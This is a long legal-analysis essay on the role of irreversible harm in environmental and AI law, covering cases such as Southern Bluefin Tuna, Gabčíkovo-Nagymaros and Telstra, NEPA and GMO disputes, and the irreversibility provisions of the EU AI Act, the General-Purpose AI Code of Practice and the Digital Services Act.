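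The order was unusual because it threatened a penalty. The court said in *Poland must immediately cease its active forest management operations* (2017) that it would order Poland to pay at least €100,000 a day if it found that Poland had infringed the order. Such a threat is especially useful when the damage is permanent. A government that ignores an order to pay money can still pay later, with interest, but if it ignores an order to stop felling, the final judgment can't protect the trees it has already cut down. In April 2018 the court ruled that Poland had breached its obligations.

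### Tuna and the harm of waiting

Harm can justify an urgent order even if nobody has shown it to be irreversible. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to stop Japan's "experimental" fishing for southern bluefin tuna, which Japan carried out on top of its ordinary catch. Japan said the programme would help scientists find out whether the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand thought the stock could not withstand the extra fishing. Australia put the stock at 7–15% of its 1960 level and compared it to others that had collapsed.

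All three countries agreed that the stock was severely depleted, but disagreed about whether it was recovering and what to do. In *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), the tribunal ordered them to keep to the catch limits they had last agreed on, and to count any experimental fishing against those limits unless the others consented. According to the tribunal's press release, *Tribunal Prescribes Provisional Measures* (1999), the parties should act "with prudence and caution" to prevent "serious harm" to the stock. The order did not mention the precautionary principle by name, but the tribunal found the measures urgent while conceding that it could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", as quoted in *UNCLOS ITLOS tribunal has applied precautionary principle before*.

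Article 290 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made this easier by allowing the tribunal to prescribe measures to preserve the parties' rights or "to prevent serious harm to the marine environment". Judge Laing argued in a separate opinion that this wording does not necessarily require harm to be irreparable. Elsewhere the convention refers to harm that is "serious", "significant" or "substantial". In *Białowieża*, by contrast, the Commission had to show damage that was both serious and irreparable.

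Treves (1999), in *Southern Bluefin Tuna*, gave the best account of why the matter could not wait for the arbitral tribunal that was going to hear the full dispute. Judge Treves saw an urgent need to stop a trend towards collapse, even though he thought the stock was unlikely to collapse before the tribunal heard the case. He reasoned that each step in the decline could count as serious harm because of its "cumulative effect".

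Unlike limestone pavement, a fish population can usually recover from a bad year. It may stop recovering once too few adults are left, and nobody knew exactly where that point was for the tuna. On Treves's reasoning, a court can act against losses that are each reversible if together they are leading towards one that may not be. But many slow declines would then count as urgent. Judge Vukas, who dissented, did not find the situation urgent and pointed out that Australia and New Zealand had not offered to reduce their own catches. His objection is fair, since countries that expect a collapse would normally want to fish less themselves, but it does not show that extra fishing by Japan was safe.

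The measures were also mild. The tribunal did not close the fishery, and its order lasted only until August 2000, when the arbitral tribunal decided that it had no jurisdiction and revoked the measures. A court can more easily justify acting on uncertain evidence when its order is temporary.

### Vigilance and due diligence at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice gave a general reason for worrying about irreversibility in the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, mainly because it feared for the river's ecology and for drinking water supplies. Slovakia, which inherited the project, wanted it to continue.

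The court wrote that environmental protection requires vigilance and prevention because of the "often irreversible character of damage to the environment" and because reparation for this kind of damage has inherent limits. The second reason can justify vigilance even when the damage is not permanent. For example, a company may be able to clean a polluted river within ten years, but no payment would fully make up for the lack of fish during that time.

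The remark did not help Hungary justify abandoning the work. Hungary pleaded necessity, which allows a state to break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The court accepted that the environment could be an essential interest and that even a distant danger could be "imminent" if it was certain enough. But it found the dangers too uncertain to justify abandoning the work as a precaution, and thought Hungary had other ways of dealing with them.

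That is hard to reconcile with Principle 15, which governments had adopted five years earlier. Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, asks why the court failed to apply the precautionary principle and how it avoided doing so. One answer is that a plea of necessity excuses a state for breaking a treaty, so a court has good reason to demand strong evidence before accepting it. Judge Weeramantry gave another in his separate opinion. He wrote that Hungary's arguments "could well have proved conclusive" if environmental harm had been the only consideration, but the project was also important for Slovakia's development. He used the principle of sustainable development to balance the two.

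Precaution has a firmer place in the court's climate change opinion of 23 July 2025, which the UN General Assembly requested. The court listed precaution among the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules, according to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). It used the phrase "precautionary approach or principle", which avoids the old argument over which term is right, and did not declare precaution a separate rule of customary law. By contrast, it did not consider the polluter-pays principle part of the applicable law.

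The binding rule behind the opinion is the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The duty arises when there is a risk of such harm, which depends on both the probability of the harm and its severity. The court quoted "serious or irreversible damage" from Principle 15 but did not make irreversibility a condition of this duty. A state could therefore breach it over a large oil spill even if the coast recovered. The extinction of an obscure beetle species, though irreversible, would fall under the duty only if it counted as significant harm.

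Whether harm is permanent still affects what the duty requires. States have to consider the long-term risks of what they do now, and the more serious the possible harm, the more they must do to prevent it. The court justified taking future generations' interests into account partly by quoting the IPCC's finding that many changes to the climate will be irreversible for centuries or millennia, but it did not attach a separate legal consequence to that finding.

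The duty is one of due diligence, so states must do what they reasonably can but are not in breach merely because harm occurs. The ICJ called the standard for the climate "stringent", mainly because scientists know so much about the risk, which it considered "indisputably established". Under Preston's test in *Telstra*, well-understood threats call for ordinary prevention, and precaution applies only to uncertain ones. The ICJ instead treats precaution as part of the duty of prevention, so the same duty requires more of a state as the evidence improves.

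For uncertain risks, the ICJ adopted a standard that ITLOS had used in 2011 for mining on the deep seabed. A state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This resembles the scientific plausibility that Preston required, but he used it to decide whether the burden of proof should shift to a developer. Under the ICJ's standard, a state may not ignore plausible indications, but the right response depends on the circumstances. These include the state's resources and may include the cost of the available technology, although a lack of resources does not justify "undue delay" or a general exemption.

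The ICJ also said that due diligence requires states to "actively pursue the scientific information" they need to judge how likely and how serious the harm is. States must also provide for environmental impact assessments of particularly significant projects that would add to greenhouse gas emissions. Under this approach, a government cannot use a lack of evidence as a defence if it had the means to look and chose not to. A poor state may have an excuse if it lacks the capacity to obtain the science or act on it. At Brown Mountain, by contrast, a conservation group had to do much of the searching for evidence before a judge would restrict the logging.

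## Whether courts and regulators have been consistent

Courts and regulators have not given irreversibility a consistent role, mostly because the legal texts differ. If one statute makes irreversible damage a condition for acting and another requires it to be disclosed, two judges can apply them faithfully and reach opposite results. There is also some inconsistency in the strict sense, where courts or regulators apply the same text differently to similar facts. This is more common among regulators, but the main studies did not examine irreversibility separately.

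### Different texts, different roles

The table includes the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. It also includes the World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which limits the trade restrictions that governments may impose to protect food safety and animal and plant health.

| Law and leading cases | Role of irreversibility | Alternative or cumulative test | Evidence needed | Who bears the burden | Effect if met |
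|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian statutes (*Telstra*, *Environment East Gippsland*) | Part of the threshold | Alternative: serious or irreversible | Plausible threat and considerable uncertainty | Challenger, then developer | Proportionate precautions; project may still proceed |
| EU precautionary principle (*Pfizer*, *Bayer*) | Weighing factor | Neither | Scientific support for the risk | Authority; for pesticides, then the manufacturer | Authority may restrict |
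| EU Habitats Directive (*Sweetman*) | Helps decide whether a site keeps its integrity | Neither; lasting loss of a protected feature is enough | Reasonable scientific doubt | Whoever wants approval | Refusal, unless an exception applies |
| REACH, Article 57(f) (*Hitachi*, *PlasticsEurope*) | One point of comparison with other chemicals | Neither; effects must be serious | Probable serious effects | Authority | Listing |
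| EU urgent orders (*Białowieża*) | Condition, in the form of "irreparable" harm | Cumulative: serious and irreparable | Arguable case and urgency | Applicant | Temporary halt |
| Duty to prevent harm (ICJ climate opinion) | Can raise the care required | Neither; harm must be significant | Plausible indications | State must look for evidence | Due diligence |
| Inter-American climate opinion | Part of the prohibited harm | Cumulative: massive and irreversible | Not specified | Not specified | Absolute prohibition |
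| NEPA | Subject to disclose | Cumulative wording: "irreversible and irretrievable" | Ordinary study of the project | Agency | Disclosure |
| SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 (*EC–Biotech*) | None | Neither | Too little for a risk assessment | Complaining country | Provisional restriction |

Courts and agencies in different countries could treat the same loss differently while each following their own law. If a quarry would wipe out an obscure beetle species, an Australian judge might find the threshold of "serious or irreversible damage" met. An EU judge deciding whether to halt the work would also ask whether the loss was serious. An American agency could describe the loss in its report and then approve the quarry.

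### What the empirical studies measured

Garnett and Parsons (*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, 2017) asked whether the EU institutions applied precaution consistently and followed the Commission's 2000 guidance. They searched the EU's legal database for the phrase "precautionary principle" and found 40 directives, 32 regulations, 41 decisions and 109 judgments. They then chose 15 cases for close reading: four directives, four regulations, three decisions, and four judgments in disputes between member states and the Commission. They rated each case by the severity of the possible harm, the standard of proof and the action taken, and placed it on a scale from weak to strong precaution.

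The study rated three of the eight pieces of legislation strong, three moderate and two weak, and found "very little consistency" in the conditions for acting. The decisions and judgments were more alike, with five of the seven rated weak because the institutions demanded firm evidence before allowing a restriction. In one of these, the Court of Justice ruled against a Dutch policy of banning vitamins in breakfast cereal unless the population needed them. The main exception was the ban on British beef during the BSE crisis, which was rated moderate to strong.

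The result for legislation is weak evidence of inconsistency in the strict sense. The EU's law on offshore drilling requires more evidence than its law on genetically modified organisms, but the two laws cover different hazards, and a legislature may decide to be more careful about one than the other. The result for decisions and judgments is more relevant, but it comes from seven cases, none of them purely environmental. The researchers picked these cases because they were informative, so the result can't show how common inconsistency is.

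Garnett and Parsons did not rate irreversibility. In their scheme, a grave harm that is reversed within ten years and a permanent one would both count as "severe". They also misquote Principle 15, writing "and" instead of "or". The pesticide company Syngenta, which was challenging the EU's neonicotinoid restrictions at the time, paid for the research. According to Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle*, Syngenta invited the researchers to do the work and insisted on their complete academic freedom. A finding that precaution is unpredictable suits a pesticide maker, but the article includes the reasons for each rating, so readers can check them.

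RECIPES, an EU-funded project on precaution and innovation, covered much more material in less depth. Its *Taking stock as a basis for the effect of the precautionary principle* (2020) reviews literature, legislation and case law from 2000 to October 2019, at the international and EU levels and in Denmark, Italy, Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Norway. The project's policy brief, *Precaution and innovation*, counts 135 EU legal acts from 2000 to 2019 that use the term "precautionary principle", of which 94 were still in force in July 2019. Only 27 of those mention it in their binding provisions. Most of the others mention it only in the recitals, the introductory passages that explain an act's purpose, and few of the acts define it.

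RECIPES found that judges mostly check procedure and look for manifest errors. An individual applicant invoked the precautionary principle and won in only one of the cases it analysed, BASF's challenge to the fipronil restrictions. The brief has no figures on irreversibility. A court that rarely overturns regulators' decisions will look consistent in a count of outcomes, even if those regulators disagree with one another.

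Some legal scholars are harsher about the EU courts. Janssen and Van Asselt found inconsistencies in the rulings that followed *Pfizer*. *Handling Uncertain Risks* (2017) tests their findings against later rulings, including ones on a fungicide and on fuel additives, and warns that the precautionary principle could become "an empty tool".

The newest count is a student thesis, *Endangered Species Litigation and the Precautionary Principle* (Rao 2023), which analysed 36 cases from the United States, Canada and Australia to see how judges used precaution to protect endangered species. Extinction is permanent and usually grave as well, so these cases cannot be used to separate the effect of irreversibility from that of seriousness. That would require comparing cases under the same text in which the possible harms were about equally serious but only some were permanent, and none of these studies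 does so.

### Australian judges and their shared test

Australia is a good place to look for strict inconsistency because its statutes use similar wording and its judges cite one another. *Responding to Ecological Uncertainty in the Context of Climate Change* (Schuijers 2023) reviews thirty years of Australian cases and finds that courts have repeatedly endorsed Preston's two conditions. In 2022 the Federal Court confirmed that the conditions apply under the main federal environmental statute.

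The disagreements about the conditions themselves are small. In the Leadbeater's possum case, Justice Mortimer treated the threat of damage as the trigger and the rule about uncertainty as its consequence, whereas Osborn had treated the two as separate conditions. She said his approach would have led her to the same result, and the appeal judges held that she was entitled to depart from it. Victoria later amended its logging code to adopt Osborn's version. Judges have also described the necessary uncertainty as "considerable" or "substantial", but that difference seems unlikely to decide many cases.

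There is more room for disagreement about what happens once the conditions hold. In a 2009 case about a Tasmanian pulp mill, Justice Tracey held that the federal environment minister had to take account of the precautionary principle but could decide how much weight to give it. In 2022 Justice Moshinsky found that another minister's delegate had failed to take account of it when considering works for a mine-waste facility in a Tasmanian rainforest. The delegate had identified threats to the masked owl without deciding whether they were serious or irreversible. The two rulings are consistent, but they leave ministers a great deal of freedom. Two ministers who each found a threat of irreversible damage could reach opposite decisions on similar mines, and a court could uphold both.

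Schuijers argues that once the conditions for precaution are met, decision-makers must take precautionary measures, however strong the economic case against them. That would make decisions more consistent, though ministers could still choose among proportionate measures. She also observes that courts do not shift the burden of proof as Preston described. When they review a minister's decision, they don't usually require the developer to prove that the risk is negligible, or treat the damage as certain if the developer can't. She thinks it is more accurate to say that the person who alleges a threat has less to prove.

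The decision on the Carmichael coal mine in Queensland comes closest to conflicting with the forestry cases. In 2015 the Queensland Land Court accepted that important information about the mine's effects on groundwater and springs was missing, but found that mining could begin if the company monitored the effects and adapted. At Brown Mountain, Osborn had ordered surveys before any logging. The difference is defensible if monitoring can give warning before a spring dries up, since felling a tree gives no such warning. Later modelling predicted that the mine would affect the springs more than the permitted limit allowed, and the state prohibited underground mining until the company could show that it would comply. The safeguard worked to that extent, but it depended on someone running the new model in time.

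### Disclosure under American law

Under NEPA, a federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement has always had to identify any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". Many agencies treat the two adjectives as separate categories, in effect reading "and" as "or". Mining an ore deposit, for example, is an irreversible commitment, while an irretrievable one is a temporary loss, such as the timber that cannot grow while a ski run occupies the land.

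The duty is only to disclose, so an agency may state that a project will permanently destroy a wetland and then approve the project, as long as no other law forbids this.

American courts have also used the phrase to decide *when* an agency must complete its review, and here they did apply one statute differently to similar facts. In *Park County Resource Council v. US Department of Agriculture* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted an oil and gas lease in a Wyoming national forest without a full statement, partly because any drilling was still speculative. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a different appeals court held that selling such leases in Montana's national forests committed resources irreversibly unless the government kept the right to forbid all activity on the surface, so the agencies needed a full statement before selling any lease without that right. The first court moved closer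 to the *Conner* view in a 2009 case about leases in New Mexico, but for the two decades before that, whether a lease counted as an irreversible commitment could depend on which state the forest was in.

Congress narrowed the disclosure duty in its 2023 debt ceiling law. According to Parsons Behle's *Debt Ceiling Legislation Includes Significant Amendments to National Environmental Policy Act*, agencies now have to identify irreversible and irretrievable commitments of "Federal resources" instead of just "resources". A summary co-written by Bella Spies adds that they need to consider only the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of an action. If a company needs a federal permit to clear private woodland, the agency may no longer have to list the trees as an irreversible commitment, but it must still discuss their loss if that is reasonably foreseeable.

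The Supreme Court's ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025) makes any gap in a statement harder to challenge, although the case did not concern this clause. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, and a lower court wanted the board to say more about the extra drilling and refining that would result. The Supreme Court held that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer substantially to agencies on how much detail to include. Agencies must still disclose irreversible commitments, but one agency can now describe them in much less detail than another with less risk that a court will object.

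### Genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified crops often argue that their spread is irreversible. Pollen and seed can carry the new genes into neighbouring fields and sometimes wild relatives, and nobody can recall them. Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, applies a strong form of precaution to these crops, although he reserves it for systemic harm that could end in "total irreversible ruin". A gene that spreads permanently but does little harm would not meet that test.

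The introduction to the EU's 2001 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms warns that the effects of a release "may be irreversible", and the directive requires an assessment of each organism beforehand and monitoring afterwards. The United States decided in 1986 to rely on existing statutes and to regulate products according to their risks, regardless of how they were made. For most crops, the Department of Agriculture asked whether the plant might be a plant pest, and irreversibility had no particular role in that question.

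The issue came up in American courts under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). In 2005 the Department of Agriculture allowed unrestricted planting of a herbicide-tolerant alfalfa without preparing a full impact statement. A federal judge in California, concerned that the crop's genes would spread to other farmers' alfalfa, ordered the department to prepare one and banned most planting in the meantime. In *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court lifted the ban because the department might be able to permit limited planting that would not cause the objectors irreparable harm. The department completed the statement and again allowed unrestricted planting in 2011. The possibility of permanent spread had led to a delay and a full impact statement, which is roughly what a disclosure law like NEPA can achieve.

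Europe and the United States applied different laws, so their disagreement is not strictly an inconsistency. The disagreement within Europe is harder to excuse, because governments reached opposite conclusions about the same crops under the same EU law. Six member states used safeguard clauses in that law to ban crops the EU had already approved, while other states let farmers grow or sell them. The EU's scientific committees had reviewed the reasons for the bans and seen no need to change their assessments.

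At the WTO, the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged both these bans and the EU's general halt on approvals between 1999 and 2003. In 2006 the panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay and that the bans were not based on proper risk assessments. The EU relied on Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which lets states take provisional measures when scientific information is "insufficient" (Ferri 2025, *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies*). The panel rejected this defence because there was enough evidence to assess the risks. That finding did not depend on whether genes would spread permanently. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe, and it declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle of international law. According to RECIPES, the WTO's dispute bodies have consistently refused to apply the precautionary principle in favour of trade restrictions.

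Differences in evidence explain an apparent inconsistency in the Commission's decisions. In 1999 it let the Netherlands keep tight limits on creosote, a wood preservative, but in 2003 it refused to let Austria ban genetically modified organisms in one region. The Dutch government had new research on risks that local conditions made worse, while Austria had not shown that its region faced any special danger. Garnett and Parsons rate the possible harm in the Austrian case "moderate-to-low", but the harm in the 2001 directive "severe". Modified plants can spread as permanently in Austria as elsewhere, so the lower rating probably reflects how little Austria had proved.

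### Explanations for the variation

Vague wording is the most obvious explanation for inconsistent decisions. The Productivity Commission's *Precaution and the precautionary principle* notes that Australian versions based on Rio permit precautionary measures without specifying what kind or how much. Ferri finds the EU principle still uncertain in its definition, scope and application. But Australian judges, working from the same vague wording, mostly agreed on the test set out in *Telstra*. Vagueness is more of a problem for a minister choosing between a ban and a monitoring programme, because precedents offer less help with that choice.

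Judicial deference explains more of the inconsistency among regulators. A judge who checks only whether an agency followed the procedure and considered the evidence can uphold opposite decisions without contradicting herself. RECIPES's findings, the pulp mill ruling and *Seven County* all fit this explanation. Judges have good reasons to defer, but when they do, there may be nobody else comparing regulators' decisions with one another.

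A more sceptical explanation is that seriousness decides most cases and courts mention irreversibility for emphasis. Garnett and Parsons found that the institutions asked for less evidence when a threat to human health was severe, most clearly in the BSE case. Australian judges have also written "serious and irreversible" where the text has "or", with no apparent effect on the result. *Sweetman* is the best counterexample, because the permanence of a very small loss decided the case. The Habitats Directive protects particular features of particular sites, so the court could ask whether a feature would survive instead of how much the loss mattered overall. Irreversibility seems most likely to affect a decision independently of seriousness when the law specifies what must be preserved.

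Some variation is reasonable because the contexts differ. A duty to disclose can cover many more harms than a ban, because writing a paragraph takes little effort. It also makes sense to demand more evidence against a product that regulators have already studied. The Court of Justice was fairly lenient with Italy over the lightly tested maize foods in *Monsanto Agricoltura*, but in *Fidenato* (2017) it held that Italy could not use emergency powers to ban a fully assessed maize without evidence of a serious risk. RECIPES reports that some people think the lack of a uniform definition is necessary for flexibility, while others think it undermines legal certainty. ClientEarth's *Approaches to precaution* (2020) describes the EU's use of the principle as "far-reaching and systematic".

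Local conditions are a poor defence of the national crop bans. Differences between countries could justify different rules (Austria and Spain, for example, may have different wild relatives growing near their fields), but a government has to show that those differences matter. The WTO panel found that none of the six governments had based its bans on a proper risk assessment. In 2015 the EU changed the law so that member states could prohibit cultivation for other reasons, such as land use or farm policy, without having to prove that the crops were dangerous.

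## Irreversibility in AI laws and official codes

Rules for AI mostly treat irreversibility as one consideration among several, as EU chemicals law does. The main exception is an incident-reporting rule in the EU's AI Act, under which a disruption of critical infrastructure is reportable only if it is both serious and irreversible. A Brazilian bill comes closest to the reasoning behind Principle 15, because it links irreversible harm to incomplete evidence.

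The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of the high-risk uses, in areas such as hiring, education and policing. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

### Extending the high-risk list

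Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to Annex III without proposing a new law, although the European Parliament or the Council can object. A new use must fall within an area the annex already covers and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses listed there. The Commission therefore has to compare different kinds of harm, as ECHA does when it decides whether a chemical raises an "equivalent level of concern".

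Article 7(2) lists eleven factors for this comparison, including how widely people use a system, how independently it acts and what benefits it brings. Point (i), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is the extent to which the system's outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting it. But outcomes that harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered" easy to correct or reverse.

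Suppose the Commission is considering whether to list software that picks employees for training courses. The software turns out to favour younger workers, and an employer offers the older ones places on next month's course. Because discrimination affects a fundamental right, the mistake does not count as easy to correct under Article 7(2), even though most people would call it that.

This rule makes the reversibility factor of little use in deciding which uses to list. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Act treats those harms as hard to reverse. The factor will therefore support listing nearly every candidate, and the Commission can't use it to distinguish a missed training course from a wrongful arrest. The Commission has to rely on another factor, the extent and intensity of the harm, to make that distinction.

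The Commission's original 2021 proposal applied the rule only to health and safety, so a company could still have argued that a violation of someone's rights was easy to correct. Legislators had good reason to rule out that argument, because developers can often correct a program's output within minutes, but the person it affected may already have lost a home or spent a night in jail. The drawback of the broader rule is that, in most cases, irreversibility no longer helps distinguish one harm from another.

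Under the rule, an outcome that is not "easily" reversible may still be reversible with some effort, and even permanent harm does not oblige the Commission to list a use. Irreversibility is a factor to be weighed, as it is in the EU courts' case law on precaution.

### Serious and irreversible disruption

Irreversibility has a more decisive role in Article 3(49), which defines a "serious incident". An incident qualifies if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

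- a death, or a serious injury or illness
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Any one of the four results is enough, but a disruption to infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible.

The classification affects how quickly a company must report. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* lists shorter limits of ten days if someone may have died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The two-day limit also applies to widespread infringements, which harm the collective interests of people in several countries.

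If "irreversible" is read strictly, the infrastructure test would cover almost nothing. Suppose an AI system that manages an electricity grid destroys several large transformers, and a region has only intermittent power for eighteen months while manufacturers build new ones. A lawyer could argue that the disruption was reversible because full power eventually returned. As with environmental damage, the definition of "irreversible" needs a limit of time or cost.

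A disruption could sensibly count as "irreversible" when the operator cannot restore normal service with the staff and equipment it has. The two-day reporting deadline supports this reading, since the authorities most need early warning when an operator cannot solve the problem alone. A provider could also judge within two days whether the disruption met this test. If "irreversible" meant permanent, the provider might not know for months whether the deadline had applied. Article 73 partly addresses this uncertainty by letting providers submit an incomplete report first.

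Much of what the strict reading leaves out is still reportable under the other headings. If a power cut kills a hospital patient, the provider must report the death, and burnt-out transformers are probably serious harm to property. But the provider then has ten or fifteen days to report instead of two. A long power cut that causes no deaths or damage might not be reportable at all.

Operators in some sectors already have to report incidents under other EU laws, such as the NIS-2 Directive on cybersecurity. According to Latham & Watkins, draft guidance that the Commission published in September 2025 would limit reports under Article 73 in those sectors to violations of fundamental rights, and other incidents would go through the existing channels. This would avoid duplicate reports, but the test of irreversibility would often not apply to the infrastructure it was written for.

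The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft covers only high-risk systems. Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act does not set a deadline in days for these reports.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, through a regulation that the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full. It did not change the wording of Article 7(2) or Article 3(49), but it postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 7:

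| Rules | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products covered by other EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The definition of a serious incident has applied since February 2025, but in practice the reporting duty in Article 73 covers no systems until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect. Even then, a system already on the market will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly.

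Under the amendments, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, instead of a national authority. The two-day limit still applies. The change excludes systems that Annex III lists under critical infrastructure, so national authorities will receive most of the reports in which irreversibility matters.

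### Precaution in the Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice* explains how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use it to show compliance. The listed signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

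One chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk. In recital (g), signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where the lack or quality of scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". Like the EU courts, the recital does not require the possible harm to be irreversible.

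The only consequence the recital states is that providers should take into account where current rates of adoption and the development of models seem to be heading when they identify systemic risks. Suppose a company's last three models found one in forty, one in twenty and then one in ten of the security flaws in a set of test programs. The company should not leave cyberattacks off its list of risks just because the latest score is poor. A forecast based on this trend can be wrong, but it rests on measurements, so it is not the kind of conjecture that the EU courts reject as hypothetical risk.

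Other parts of the chapter are more demanding than the recital, although they do not mention precaution. A provider must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and add a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards. It may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, and it must give the AI Office a detailed justification. The provider therefore has to make the case for safety, as a pesticide manufacturer does, but unlike the manufacturer it also writes the criteria it must meet.

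### Harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse"

Irreversibility appears in an appendix on the nature of systemic risks. Appendix 1.2.2 lists six "contributing characteristics", one of which is that a risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse". The others are that the risk:

- grows with the model's capabilities
- grows with its reach
- can materialise quickly
- can set off other risks
- can have large effects even if only a few people or events trigger it

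Samwald and colleagues define irreversibility more carefully than most environmental texts do. A risk is irreversible if it would create lasting changes that are permanent or that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to repair. This definition takes human repair into account, which the IPCC's definitions do not. Someone must still decide what is "extraordinary", because a repair that is routine for a large bank may be beyond the means of a village school.

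This characteristic matters at the first stage of a provider's assessment. The provider lists risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, then analyses the nature of each and decides which are systemic. A systemic risk must have three essential characteristics: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The contributing characteristics inform the decision, but a risk can be systemic without any of them.

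Suppose a new model can work out who wrote an anonymous text and can also make thousands of false restaurant bookings. A restaurant can cancel the bookings, but once someone has published a whistleblower's name, nobody can make it secret again. This gives the provider a reason to treat the loss of anonymity, but perhaps not the false bookings, as a systemic risk. However, if much weaker models can identify writers equally well, the risk is not specific to advanced models and does not qualify as systemic, even if the harm is permanent.

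Irreversibility makes no difference for the best-known dangers at this stage, because the Code requires every signatory to assess four risks in any case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Irreversibility can matter only for other risks, such as those to privacy, the environment or democratic processes.

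Once a provider has identified a risk, it must estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It can count irreversibility as part of severity, but the Code contains no instruction to do so. The Code also gives irreversibility no set role in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For the four named dangers, that decision must use tiers based on what the model can do. This is a weakness, because irreversibility seems at least as relevant to whether a company should release a model as to which risks it should study.

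The Code takes some account of irreversible releases, though it doesn't use the word "irreversible". One of its examples of a safety measure is to expand access to a model in stages and not publish the weights at first. If the risks become unacceptable, a provider may have to withdraw or recall the model, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. A provider therefore has reason to want a larger safety margin before publishing weights, and the Code allows for this by requiring a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk".

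### Reporting deadlines for general-purpose models

The Code also sets reporting deadlines, which Article 55 lacks. A provider has two days to report that its model led to "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

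Theft of model weights comes under the five-day limit, along with other cybersecurity breaches. This is odd if the shortest deadline is meant for irreversible events, because such a theft is much harder to undo than most disruptions of a power grid. The drafters kept the Act's wording for infrastructure and added a category for breaches, rather than ranking all incidents by how permanent the damage is.

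It is also unclear whether the definition in the appendix applies to these reports, because it defines "difficult or impossible to reverse", whereas the reporting rule uses only "irreversible". A company could argue that a disruption needing extraordinary effort to repair is difficult to reverse but not irreversible. However, the Code directs signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which late reports of the worst disruptions would not serve.

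Under the Code, a serious incident can be "resolved" even if the harm is permanent. It counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to deal with related risks. Without the words "if possible", an incident in which a model contributed to a death could never be resolved, and the provider could never finish its report. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

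### Online platforms and human rights assessments

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers the algorithms that choose what people see on the largest online platforms and search engines, although it is not mainly about AI. Providers of these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess systemic risks each year, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, taking into account severity and probability. Under Recital 79, providers judging the significance of an impact "could assess", for example, whether it might affect many people, "its potential irreversibility", or how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation.

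Here too, irreversibility is a factor to weigh, and considering it is optional. Like a treaty's preamble, a recital creates no duties, and the word "could" weakens it further. The recital might still help a regulator criticise a poor assessment. If an AI tool on a platform produces fake intimate images of real people, the company can delete the posts but not the copies users have saved. An assessment that measured only how fast moderators removed posts would miss much of the harm.

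The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires states that join the treaty to have measures for assessing and reducing AI risks, taking due account of "the severity and probability of potential impacts". The article does not mention irreversibility. It also requires each state to assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a state can consider banning a use even if its harm is reversible.

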